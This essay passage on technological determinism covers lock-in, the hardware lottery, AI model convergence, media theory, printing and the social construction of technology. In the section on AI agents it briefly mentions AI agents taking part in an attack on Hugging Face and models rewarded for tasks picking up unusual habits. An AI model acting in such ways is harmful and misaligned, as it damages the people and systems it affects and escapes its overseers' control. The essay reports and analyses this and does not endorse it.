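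A discovery that everyone misses this year may still be made later. Clancy estimates that if somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing a given idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. He concludes that ideas that look important beforehand probably have backup discoverers, but ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards may not.

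Even if inventors often arrived at the same solution, that would not prove it was the only good one. They start with the same materials and machines, so they may all settle on the good solution closest to what already exists. Collins, in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, points out that if the fitness landscape has many peaks, inventors may converge on a local one and never find the others.

### How early luck can decide a market

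Inventing a design doesn't ensure that people will adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied adoption in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some products have *increasing returns*, meaning they become more valuable as more people use them. A popular computer, for instance, attracts more software and more people who know how to repair it.

Arthur's basic model has two competing technologies and two kinds of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. Suppose engineers value technology A at 10 points and B at 7, while shopkeepers value A at 7 and B at 10. Each existing user of a technology adds one point to its value.

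| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 7 | A | 1 and 0 |
| Engineer | 11 | 7 | A | 2 and 0 |
| Shopkeeper | 9 | 10 | B | 2 and 1 |
| Engineer | 12 | 8 | A | 3 and 1 |
| Engineer | 13 | 8 | A | 4 and 1 |
| Engineer | 14 | 8 | A | 5 and 1 |
| Shopkeeper | 12 | 11 | A | 6 and 1 |

The last shopkeeper prefers B but buys A, because so many others have it. From then on, every buyer chooses A whatever their taste, and its lead only grows, a result called *lock-in*. If shopkeepers had happened to arrive first, B could have won in the same way. Without increasing returns, each group would keep buying its favourite and the market would split roughly in half.

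In this model, a single technology will almost certainly take over, but no one can predict which. A forecaster might therefore be right about the general shape of an industry but wrong about the technology its customers end up using.

The winner isn't necessarily the better technology either. Suppose A has 100 users and B has one when engineers find a way to make B 50 points better. A new shopkeeper still gets 107 points from A and only 61 from B, so she buys A. Everyone would gain about 50 points if they all switched together, but nobody would gain by switching alone.

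Real markets can move from A to B in ways the simple model leaves out. The maker of B could give away the first thousand copies and recover the cost later, or sell an adapter that makes B work with A's accessories. Large customers, such as governments, can also switch all at once.

### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriters of the 1870s jammed when neighbouring typebars struck in quick succession, and QWERTY reduced the problem. Typists then learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, which gave offices a reason to keep buying them. QWERTY remained in use even though better machines soon made jamming less of a concern.

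David thought the world had settled on an inferior keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on it covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments, as well as evidence that Dvorak was involved in them and had a financial interest in the result. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis added that QWERTY had beaten several competing keyboards in its early years, and that anyone who owned a much better design would have had good reason to help customers switch.

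There is a good case that QWERTY is not a costly mistake, but that doesn't settle whether history could have produced another layout. If several layouts work about equally well, technical merit cannot explain why one of them is everywhere, and early events are a more likely explanation. Phones have no typebars to jam, yet most of their keyboards still use QWERTY. A forecaster in 1870 might have predicted that offices would have writing machines, but could hardly have predicted the order of the keys.

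### Societies that developed separately

Regions that were long isolated from each other allow a rough test of whether technology follows a fixed sequence. Kelly used a catalogue by the archaeologist John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia). He compared the order in which they appeared in each region. The orders had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. With the Americas included, it was 0.85.

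Some of this order is unavoidable, since people have to make blades before they can make axes. But Kelly points out that rock art always came before sewing, and pottery before metalwork, for no obvious reason. These regularities are the best evidence for his thesis, because people in distant regions had little chance to copy one another.

However, the catalogue can't show how often societies diverged, because it includes only innovations that appeared in all three regions. Even so, only 22 of the 53 were also invented in the Americas. The high correlation shows that the inventions these regions shared came in a similar order, not that the regions invented the same things.

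In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas describes cases that such lists omit. Cahokia, a city in North America, developed a complex and powerful hierarchy without writing. Pacific islanders made stick charts to help them remember how to navigate. The Khitan, who ruled an empire in northern China, ran two systems of government side by side. Maas thinks cases like these show that technology has more workable paths than people naively assume, though not an unlimited number.

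The surviving evidence may also make the past look too uniform. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers more than 400 feet high in what is now Peshawar. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and nothing remains of them. Stone monuments are much more likely to survive, so archaeologists may overestimate how many societies relied on them.

A determinist can reply that such cases are weak evidence about the modern world. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that technical change follows a more definite path under capitalism, because an "economic force field" guides it. Trade, patents and military rivalry now expose every country to the same pressures, and a useful invention reaches all of them within a few years. Maas accepts that recent history is the better guide but sees no principled reason to ignore earlier history. Historians still disagree about what caused the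 industrial revolution, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier choices were irrelevant to it. Maas adds that slow change can make the effects of a single technology easier to study.

His reply shows that premodern cases deserve some weight, but not how much. An unusual technology that survived for centuries in one valley might quickly disappear once it faced foreign competition. More recent cases of isolation are therefore especially useful, and Clancy describes two. During the First World War, scientific journals took more than a year to reach enemy countries, and scientists cited papers from the other side far less. The two sides' research topics diverged further each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that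 Soviet researchers had already studied extensively.

So modern science can diverge within a few years when communication breaks down. This also weakens the argument from a connected world. If contact keeps researchers on the same path, the similarity of their work is evidence that they read one another, not necessarily that only one path exists.

### The hardware lottery

AI researchers are exceptionally well connected, and most of them use similar chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

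Neural networks are her main example. By the late 1980s researchers had the essential method for training them, but the networks needed huge numbers of multiplications done at the same time, and ordinary processors mostly worked through instructions one after another. Graphics processors, developed largely for video games, solved this problem. In 2012 a team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did a comparable task with a handful of graphics chips.

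The success of neural networks then gave manufacturers a reason to design chips for them. An idea that needs a different kind of calculation now has to be tested on those chips, so it may look slow or expensive even if it would do well on hardware designed for it. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, except that the advantage comes from existing chips, software and trained engineers rather than from other users.

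A determinist could take the same history as evidence that chance affected when neural networks succeeded more than whether they did, since they became the dominant method despite decades of unsuitable hardware. To show that the field is locked in to an inferior method, somebody would have to build the neglected alternative and give it a comparable investment. Few people will pay for that, so lock-in is hard to prove even if people suspect it.

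### Are AI models converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) think that AI models are becoming alike for a reason that has little to do with luck. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, named after Plato's theory of a reality behind appearances, the researchers propose that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when some models learn from pictures and others from text.

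Huh and colleagues ran one of their tests on about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the closest representations in a vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language model, and measured the share of neighbours that matched. If the two models had nothing in common, about 1% would match by chance. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 16%. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

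In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues found closer agreement among models that handle text. They learned to translate one model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations were often very close to the second model's own representations, with a similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. This would be impossible if each model organised language in its own arbitrary way.

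Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) were more sceptical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that some common measures give larger networks higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall structure of representations disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, even between vision and language models. This supports a narrower hypothesis that models converge on which things are similar, but not on a complete representation of the world.

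Shared data and methods could explain some of the remaining agreement. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar network designs and hire from the same laboratories. Some also train new models on the outputs of older ones. The models may be alike because of copying, as with the left-hand bell on Eldredge's cornets. Huh and colleagues themselves listed the hardware lottery and researchers' shared preferences as possible causes of convergence.

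Shared mistakes can help separate these explanations, because two models that give the same wrong answer cannot both have learned it from an accurate picture of the world. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same design made especially similar mistakes, as the copying explanation predicts. But the more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes across companies and designs. Shared mistakes do not prove that the models had a common source, because some questions may have one very tempting wrong answer.

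Agreement between vision and language models is harder to attribute to copying, because pictures and text are so different. But the two kinds of data are not fully independent, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and they often wrote about the things they photographed. Both kinds of model could therefore converge on what humans notice about the world, which would be a weaker result than converging on the world itself. A better test would use data that no human had selected, such as continuous recordings from robots or scientific instruments, and check whether the models still agreed on which things are alike.

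## Media history as a model for AI

Pictures and text are media as well as training data. Some historians and critics have argued that a medium changes the people who use it, whatever they use it to say. Around 1950, the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis applied this idea to empires. Stone and clay last for centuries but are hard to move, and he thought societies that relied on them tended to emphasize religion and tradition. Papyrus and paper are light, which helped officials send orders to distant provinces. On this view, a government that switched from stone to papyrus could rule a larger territory even if its decrees stayed the same.

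### The medium and the message

Marshall McLuhan, also a Canadian, extended the idea to almost every technology. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he summed it up as "the medium is the message", and by "message" he meant the change of "scale or pace or pattern" that a technology brings to human affairs. He wrote that railways created new kinds of cities and work, whatever freight they carried, and that electric light transformed life whether people used it for brain surgery or night baseball.

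The theory is hard to test because McLuhan let the same medium have opposite effects. He wrote that television made Europeans rely more on sight and Americans less, because the two cultures started with different balances of the senses. It is plausible that a technology affects different places differently, but to predict those effects, a forecaster would have to measure the balance of the senses before the medium arrived, and McLuhan offered no way to do that.

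He also compared people to bees. He wrote that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world", because people enable machines to reproduce and evolve, and gain wealth in return. Butler had made nearly the same comparison in *Erewhon*, pointing out that red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce.

Machines need people to reproduce, but this doesn't settle who controls the result. Unlike a bee pollinating a flower, an engineer designing a car is aware of what she is doing and can stop. But millions of car buyers might still produce a kind of city that none of them would have chosen, just as bees have shaped the colours and scents of flowers without intending to.

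McLuhan was only partly a fatalist about media. He thought people usually release media "long before they are thought out" but could think first, and he hoped that understanding media would increase human autonomy. Yet he also wrote that nobody can refuse the changes in perception that television brings. If he was right on both points, people have to choose before a medium spreads.

### Do media become more human?

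Bees gave flowers a direction because their tastes were fairly stable. The media theorist Paul Levinson thinks human tastes do the same for media. He calls his theory, which he developed in a 1978 dissertation later published as *Human Replay* (2017), *anthropotropic*, meaning "towards the human". He restates it in *A Response to Andrey Mir*:

1. People began with a full set of senses but could see and hear only over short distances, and spoken words vanished at once.
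2. They invented media that overcame these limits but lost something else. The telegraph carried words across great distances without the speaker's voice.
3. They then wanted both, so they replaced the telegraph with the telephone and later added video.

Levinson sometimes means "evolution" literally. According to a 1999 review by Paul Kelly, he treats DNA as an information technology and life itself as a process of gaining knowledge. His forecast does not depend on this view. It assumes only that inventors offer alternatives and the public keeps preferring the more lifelike ones.

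Film is Levinson's best case. Hollywood had almost stopped making silent features within a few years of 1927, and colour later replaced black and white. Levinson could only explain these changes after the fact, but the film director Sergei Eisenstein, whom McLuhan quotes, forecast the change to colour. Eisenstein wrote that the silent film had "cried out for sound" and that the sound film was now crying out for colour. He died in 1948, when most films were still black and white.

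Other cases fit less well:

| Choice | More lifelike option | What people did | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent or sound film | Sound | Switched quickly | Cinemas needed new equipment |
| Black-and-white or colour film | Colour | Switched slowly | Colour cost more at first |
| Text message or phone call | Call | Often chose the text | A text can wait and makes no noise |
| Flat or 3D television | 3D | Stayed with flat | Most 3D sets required special glasses |
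| Radio or television | Television | Kept both | Radio leaves the eyes free |

Manufacturers promoted 3D television heavily from about 2010, but the last major ones still making it, LG and Sony, stopped in 2017. Levinson could fairly say that wearing special glasses is not a natural way to see. Radio survived partly by changing its programmes after television arrived, as McLuhan noted. A defender of Levinson could add that hearing without seeing is natural, because it happens every night in the dark, whereas watching people talk without hearing them is not. But reading isn't natural either, and books have outlasted many rivals that were more lifelike.

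Texting is the hardest case for the theory, because the same phone can transmit a voice. One possible answer is that texts are written speech. Kahn, in *ANDREY MIR's Digital Reversals, 2025*, describes texting and tweeting as short writing that mimics speech. But if both a conversation and a written imitation of one count as "more human", almost any popular medium will confirm the theory.

One could make the theory refutable by restricting it to rival media of similar price, convenience and reach. The restricted theory would predict that people come to prefer the one closer to face-to-face conversation. Voice and video calls are a good test, since many phones offer both at little or no extra cost and both require an immediate answer. The test should exclude calls made while driving or walking, when video is a nuisance. If people who had used both for years still made most of their other calls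 by voice, that would count against Levinson's theory.

A single failure would not disprove a general trend. As with lists of simultaneous inventions, the researcher would need to choose all the pairs of rivals before checking which won. If the more lifelike option won only about half the time, there would be no trend to explain.

### Replay or replacement

Levinson's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1978 he predicted that television would lead to holography, meaning three-dimensional images with sound. He now says that television also led to the internet, which he considers vastly more important, and to the smartphone. He explains this with McLuhan's idea of *reversal*, in which a technology eventually flips into something that resembles it but is also very different. In Levinson's version, one medium can flip into several others. This version can describe what happened, but it is too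 flexible to predict which successor will matter.

The same difficulty affects his dispute about AI with Andrey Mir, whose book *The Digital Reversal* came out in 2025. Mir expects the "human replay" that Levinson describes to flip into human replacement. According to Worker and Parasite's *The Digital Reversal by Andrey Mir*, the notes to a podcast about the book, he thinks people will voluntarily give up control to get better results, as when sports teams let AI make coaching decisions.

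Levinson replies that human replay could flip into many other things. People might build lifelike devices into their bodies, much as he has titanium hips, or androids might coexist with humans as radio, books and television do with one another. But radio survived because enough people still wanted to listen to it, so the comparison is reassuring only as long as people decide which technologies to keep. If androids made those decisions, human preferences would no longer protect anyone, and Levinson's theory would no longer apply.

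Mir's coaching example at least includes a cause. A team that ignores good advice loses matches, so competition could push reluctant coaches to follow the machine's advice, as Hendrycks expects it to push companies. But this argument relies on competition, and would be just as strong if no medium had ever reversed into another.

### Did printing change Europe by itself?

The printing press is a better test of whether a medium changes society, because historians can examine what happened afterwards. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the leading argument that printing did change society. Scribes introduced new errors whenever they copied a book. Printers could produce many copies of the same text, so scholars in different cities could compare the same map or table and improve it in the next edition. Eisenstein concluded that "typographical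 fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted in A Working Library).

Eisenstein's ideas grew out of discussions led by McLuhan and others, according to Vassar College, but her claims were specific enough for historians to check. According to Trettien's reading notes, *Eisenstein 1983*, she objected that scholars applied an evolutionary model to the shift from script to print when a revolutionary one seemed more appropriate. The same objection applies to some of the theories considered earlier.

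The German abbot Johannes Trithemius argued in 1492 that monks should keep copying books by hand because parchment would outlast printed paper. He had a point about individual books, but a text can survive for centuries on fragile paper if there are enough copies, which is why Eisenstein thought printing preserved knowledge so well.

Adrian Johns rejected most of Eisenstein's argument in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). As Stallybrass summarises it, Johns held that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and that printers often sold small editions to narrow groups of readers. A printer who found a mistake halfway through a print run might correct it and sell both versions, while a rival might print the whole book without permission. Johns argued that printers, booksellers and readers had to *make* print trustworthy. Stallybrass disagrees and thinks the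 case for print's revolutionary effects is even stronger than Eisenstein proposed.

Some of those effects did not require accurate texts. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes the historian A. G. Dickens, who estimated that Martin Luther's thirty publications probably sold well over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, an average of about 10,000 each. Scribes could not easily have produced nearly that many. Luther's ideas could have spread even if every edition had contained different misprints.

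The press alone did not produce reformations, though Dickens concluded that the Reformation could scarcely have happened without it. Korean printers were using movable metal type by 1377, decades before Gutenberg, and no comparable upheaval followed. One reason may be that printing in Chinese characters required thousands of different pieces of type. Who owned the presses and what they were allowed to print probably mattered too.

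To choose between Eisenstein and Johns, one could compare cities that had similar presses but differed in whether anyone policed piracy and checked the printers' work. If texts became equally reliable in all of them, the press itself would explain most of the improvement. If reliability depended on this oversight, Johns would have the better explanation.

### The people who wanted television

Television poses a different problem for McLuhan, because inventors were looking for it long before it existed. *Television* (Williams, 1974) traces proposals for sending pictures by wire back to 1842. Paul Nipkow devised a system for scanning images in 1884, and by 1890 television had become a distinct technical goal. The first public services did not begin until the 1930s.

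Technical obstacles caused some of the delay, but Williams also blames a lack of investment. Businesses, railways and armies already had organisations that could use faster messages, but nobody had yet organised broadcasting to people's homes. The telegraph had a similar history. The British Admiralty turned down an inventor's electric telegraph in 1816. The growth of the railways later made the need clear, and working systems followed from 1837.

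Williams therefore wanted historians to restore *intention* to their accounts by asking who sought a technology and why. His history contradicts McLuhan's remark that people release media before thinking them out, at least with regard to the device itself. McLuhan could still answer that a device is easier to foresee than its effects. Nipkow intended to transmit pictures, but he could hardly have predicted how many evenings families would spend watching television.

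Later in the book Williams criticised McLuhan directly. He argued that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls it, there is no reason to debate who owns it or what they broadcast. Yet existing authorities select and control almost everything that reaches the audience. In 1950, for example, British and American viewers had similar television sets, but the BBC carried no advertisements and the American networks depended on them. Television might have kept families at home in both countries while teaching advertising jingles only to American children. McLuhan's theory better explains the first kind of effect, and Williams's the second.

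Even a famous media effect can be doubtful. In the usual story of the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate, radio listeners thought Nixon had won and television viewers preferred Kennedy. *Rethinking Media and Technology* argues that determinist assumptions have shaped how people interpret this example. Radio listeners may also have differed from television viewers in other ways, for instance in where they lived or how they usually voted. To isolate the effect of the medium, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to listen or watch.

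### Large models as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) apply this history to AI. They argue that large models are not intelligent agents in the making and have more in common with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

All technologies are cultural in the sense that people pass them on. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) uses the term *cultural technology* more narrowly, for a technology that changes how culture itself passes between people, as writing and sound recording did. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants, and of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

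Large models are also *social technologies*, like markets, because they condense more information than anyone could handle. A price reflects something about supply and demand but leaves out almost everything else, and a language model also leaves things out. Because developers train it to do well on average, Farrell and colleagues expect it to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. It might therefore make culture more uniform, although they think people could also use several models to combine different perspectives.

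Leaving details out of a summary can benefit some people at the expense of others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi give the example of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted it into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with bad until the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. People who lose out because of an AI summary may also find it hard to explain how.

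Other writers compare AI with different media, and the medium they choose affects what they expect of AI. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares it with search engines and social platforms, which draws attention to the companies that control access to information. In *Material for Thought*, Yang (2026) describes generative AI as a creative medium that, unlike inert craft materials, drifts towards a finished answer. Yang concludes that a person has to set the conditions in which it works.

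*An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (2025) compares language models with oral poetry, which is older than print. It focuses on the illiterate poets of Yugoslavia, who composed long stories as they performed them, using stock phrases and themes. A chatbot also composes its answer anew each time, a similarity that a comparison with print does not capture.

If Eisenstein was right about fixed texts, losing them could be serious. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) imagines a policy report whose readers can change the assumptions and immediately get new projections. This would be useful, but two readers could no longer be sure they were arguing about the same report. Errors would also be harder to correct. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell compares a model's false statements to errors in copying. A later scholar may find a scribe's mistake because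 it stays on the page, but a chatbot's may appear only once, in a private conversation.

If Johns was right, people can still do something about this. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel law came to limit the harm done by print, but took sustained effort to create. On this account, nobody can predict AI's effects from the models alone, because those effects will also depend on which institutions people build around the models.

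### When the technology can act

An obvious weakness of the comparison with print is that AI agents, unlike books, can act. AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example. This counts against Shalizi's claim that fearing uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

Shalizi answers that a model told to "be an agent" merely produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Even if that is true, when software carries out the commands in that text, the damage is the same whether or not the model has desires, just as the parasites in Tierra harmed their hosts without having any.

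His account of how models work is also incomplete for agents. He describes models as reproducing patterns in their training text, though he allows that later training with human feedback partly aims at something else. Developers can also reward a model for completing a task, as El and Zou rewarded theirs for winning an audience. The model may then acquire habits that are rare in human writing, and its behaviour would no longer be just a summary of human culture.

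Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but in March 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from matching human abilities to learn about the world and form new goals. They could have made their case without that judgement, because their list of social technologies includes bureaucracies. A bureaucracy is a better model for AI agents than a printing press because it collects taxes, refuses permits and sends out soldiers without having a single mind.

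In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recount, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Bureaucracies can fail this badly even though they have a safeguard that AI agents may lack. A human official who meets an unusual case can use it to rethink what a rule is for, while an algorithm may just apply the pattern it learned in training. Anyone who replaces officials with agents would need another way to notice when a rule doesn't fit.

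## Technological determinism and its critics

When Farrell and colleagues compare AI with print, they assume that people can still steer a technology after it starts to spread. Critics usually think technological determinists deny this. But "technological determinism" refers to several claims, some of which readily allow for new institutions.

### What determinists claim

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) used this remark to ask whether technology develops in a fixed order, so that the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society.

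Whether a technology develops along a fixed path and whether it shapes society are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Fishing reels may have improved in the only order their mechanics allowed, without changing any society much. A government might freely choose motorways over railways, and the motorways might then determine where people live for the next century.

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three things that writers mean by technological determinism:

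- *Normative* accounts say that people have come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity. Technology then seems to run itself, but only because people accept those standards.
- *Nomological* accounts say that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.
- *Unintended consequences* accounts say that technologies have effects that nobody foresaw.

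Bimber thought only the nomological claim, that technology develops according to natural laws and forces society to adapt, should be called technological determinism. The normative and unintended-consequences accounts both leave room for choice. People could give up their devotion to efficiency, and a carmaker who failed to foresee traffic jams could still have built something else.

Hardly any historian is a determinist by that strict standard. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe complained that critics mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike. He uses it more loosely, for views that put more emphasis on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. This makes determinism a matter of degree, so people can argue about how much of it is true and in which cases.

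### From the hand-mill to the steam-mill

Heilbroner believed that technology develops in a fixed order, at least in societies that want to develop it. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small, and that scientists can predict technology decades ahead in general terms. He did not consider this proof. As the lottery example showed, chance alone can produce a good deal of simultaneous discovery.

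His explanation for the order is more convincing than his evidence. People cannot apply knowledge they do not have, or build what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven machine in antiquity. But a steam engine that does useful work needs large, accurate iron cylinders, and in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

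But these constraints only show which steps cannot come early, not that anyone will take a step once it becomes possible. They also affect latecomers less than pioneers, since a country can import technology it never learned to make. Many people in Africa, for example, got mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

Heilbroner accepted that society influences where technology advances. Manufacturers in France and England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on because it lacked government interest or customers. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

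Heilbroner argued that each technology needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen with hand-mills could work at home and vary their hours. Steam-powered machinery required people to come to a factory and keep to its timetable. Yet the Soviet Union used much the same machinery as capitalist countries under a very different political system, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He was likewise sure only that computers would bring technicians and bureaucrats, and declined to predict whether they would bring capitalists or commissars.

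Even claims about how technology changed the workplace can be wrong. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who criticised engineers for saying that the typewriter brought women into offices. Women also worked in offices in Japan, where typewriters played little part. Comparison with a place that lacked the technology is a simple way to check such claims.

Heilbroner settled on a *soft determinism*, in which machines strongly influence how people organise production but society also influences the machines. He thought technology seemed autonomous mainly in one historical period, when markets and science had sped up technical change and the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. If he was right, stronger public control would make technology less autonomous.

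### The stirrup and the plough

The historian Lynn White made a bolder claim about social effects in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He argued that the stirrup led to feudalism in western Europe:

1. Stirrups keep a rider in the saddle, so he can strike with a lance while the weight of a charging horse is behind it.
2. Armies that fought this way had an advantage, so rulers wanted more heavy cavalry.
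3. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so rulers gave warriors land in return for military service.
4. These warriors became a landowning aristocracy.

In a 1963 review, the historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused White of drawing dubious conclusions from scanty evidence about when people adopted the stirrup and how they used it.

The comparison with England is also a problem for White's argument. The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups, yet their army fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. White knew this, and wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to enter. That is sensible, but it means the stirrup alone cannot explain why the Franks became feudal and the Anglo-Saxons did not fight as the Franks did. Part of the explanation must be that Frankish rulers had land to give away and reasons to want cavalry.

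In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) recounts White's argument about ploughs, which explains more clearly why people changed how they lived. The light ploughs of southern Europe needed two oxen, but the heavy, wet soils of the north needed a larger plough and eight oxen. Few peasants owned eight, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields, and let a village council decide when to plough and plant. White thought the medieval manor grew out of this system, though he acknowledged many exceptions.

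Comparing villages on heavy soil with villages on light soil could test this claim. Even if the claim held, it would explain cooperation between peasants better than it explained the power of a lord, because eight neighbours can share a team of oxen without working for anybody.

White's mistake is easy to repeat. Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, especially when they write about revolutions in warfare.

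### Momentum in large systems

Thomas Hughes, the historian who recounted White's argument, thought determinists had noticed a real feature of large systems but misjudged when it applies. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes his 1983 book on electrification, which treated power companies, banks and factories as parts of the same kind of system as the machines. The book also introduced *technological momentum*, the idea that people can easily redirect a young system, but that changing it becomes much harder as it gains investors, trained engineers, regulations and customers that suit its present form.

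The inventor Elmer Sperry met this resistance early in the twentieth century. He rarely found an established manufacturer that would abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and money. Several times he had to set up a new company as well as invent a new device.

London's electricity supply shows how politics can shape a system before it gains momentum. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single efficient system with a few large power stations, while greater London, Hughes reports, had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home and at the office.

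The blame lay with legislation rather than with British engineers or equipment. From 1882, Parliament had passed laws that confined electricity supply to local government boundaries, some of which dated from the Middle Ages. Local authorities could regulate or buy a company within their own area, but not a network that extended far beyond it.

By the 1920s this patchwork had momentum, since every station had equipment and customers suited to its particular supply. This made reform expensive but not impossible. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and standardised the frequency.

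Dependence on cars may be harder to reverse. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how cars led Americans to build distant suburbs and dismantle public transport. The dense cities that buses and trolleys once served no longer exist, so bringing the trolleys back is impractical. He concludes that technology as such does not determine what happens, but that large systems have "deterministic features".

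The difference is what people would have to rebuild. Engineers could connect London's houses to a different power station without moving the houses, but a city would have to bring its homes closer together to make trolleys useful again.

Momentum resembles the lock-in Arthur described, but it comes from organisations and surroundings as well as from the number of users. It can help a forecaster predict that an established system will continue in the same direction, but it doesn't help with a new system, whose direction people have yet to choose.

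### How the bicycle got its shape

*Social constructivists* study the period before a technology's design is settled. They argue that social groups and their interests shape which designs succeed and what those designs come to mean. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker set out an influential version of this view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They started from a rule in the sociology of science that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Under the same rule, historians of technology should not explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because people at the time were often arguing about whether it did.

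Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading design was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had a very large front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* explains that the historian first looks for groups whose members attached the same meaning to the machine, such as producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Young men could enjoy showing off on a tall and dangerous machine, but its height made it useless to many women and older people. Pinch and Bijker call this difference in meaning *interpretive flexibility*.

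The argument ends in *closure*, when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes "the bicycle". The air-filled tyre shows how this can happen. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes, John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. Opinion changed when the tyre turned out to make bicycles faster, which was not the problem it had been meant to solve.

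This is good evidence that an inventor's purpose need not explain an invention's success. It is weaker evidence that social groups could have chosen almost anything, because air tyres were faster and cyclists who cared about winning could hardly ignore that.

Technical factors also shaped the wheels. The pedals of an Ordinary turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider one wheel circumference, and going far with each turn required a large wheel. A wheel 1.5 metres across covers about 4.7 metres per turn, while a wheel of 0.7 metres covers only 2.2. But a chain from a 30-tooth sprocket to a 14-tooth one turns the smaller wheel 2.14 times for each turn of the pedals, which restores the distance to 4.7 metres.

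With a good chain, a low bicycle could be as fast as a high one, and its rider wouldn't fall as far, which suited nearly every group. Constructivists can explain why the high-wheeled Ordinary flourished and what each group wanted from its successor, but the low bicycle might have won under many different balances of power among those groups.

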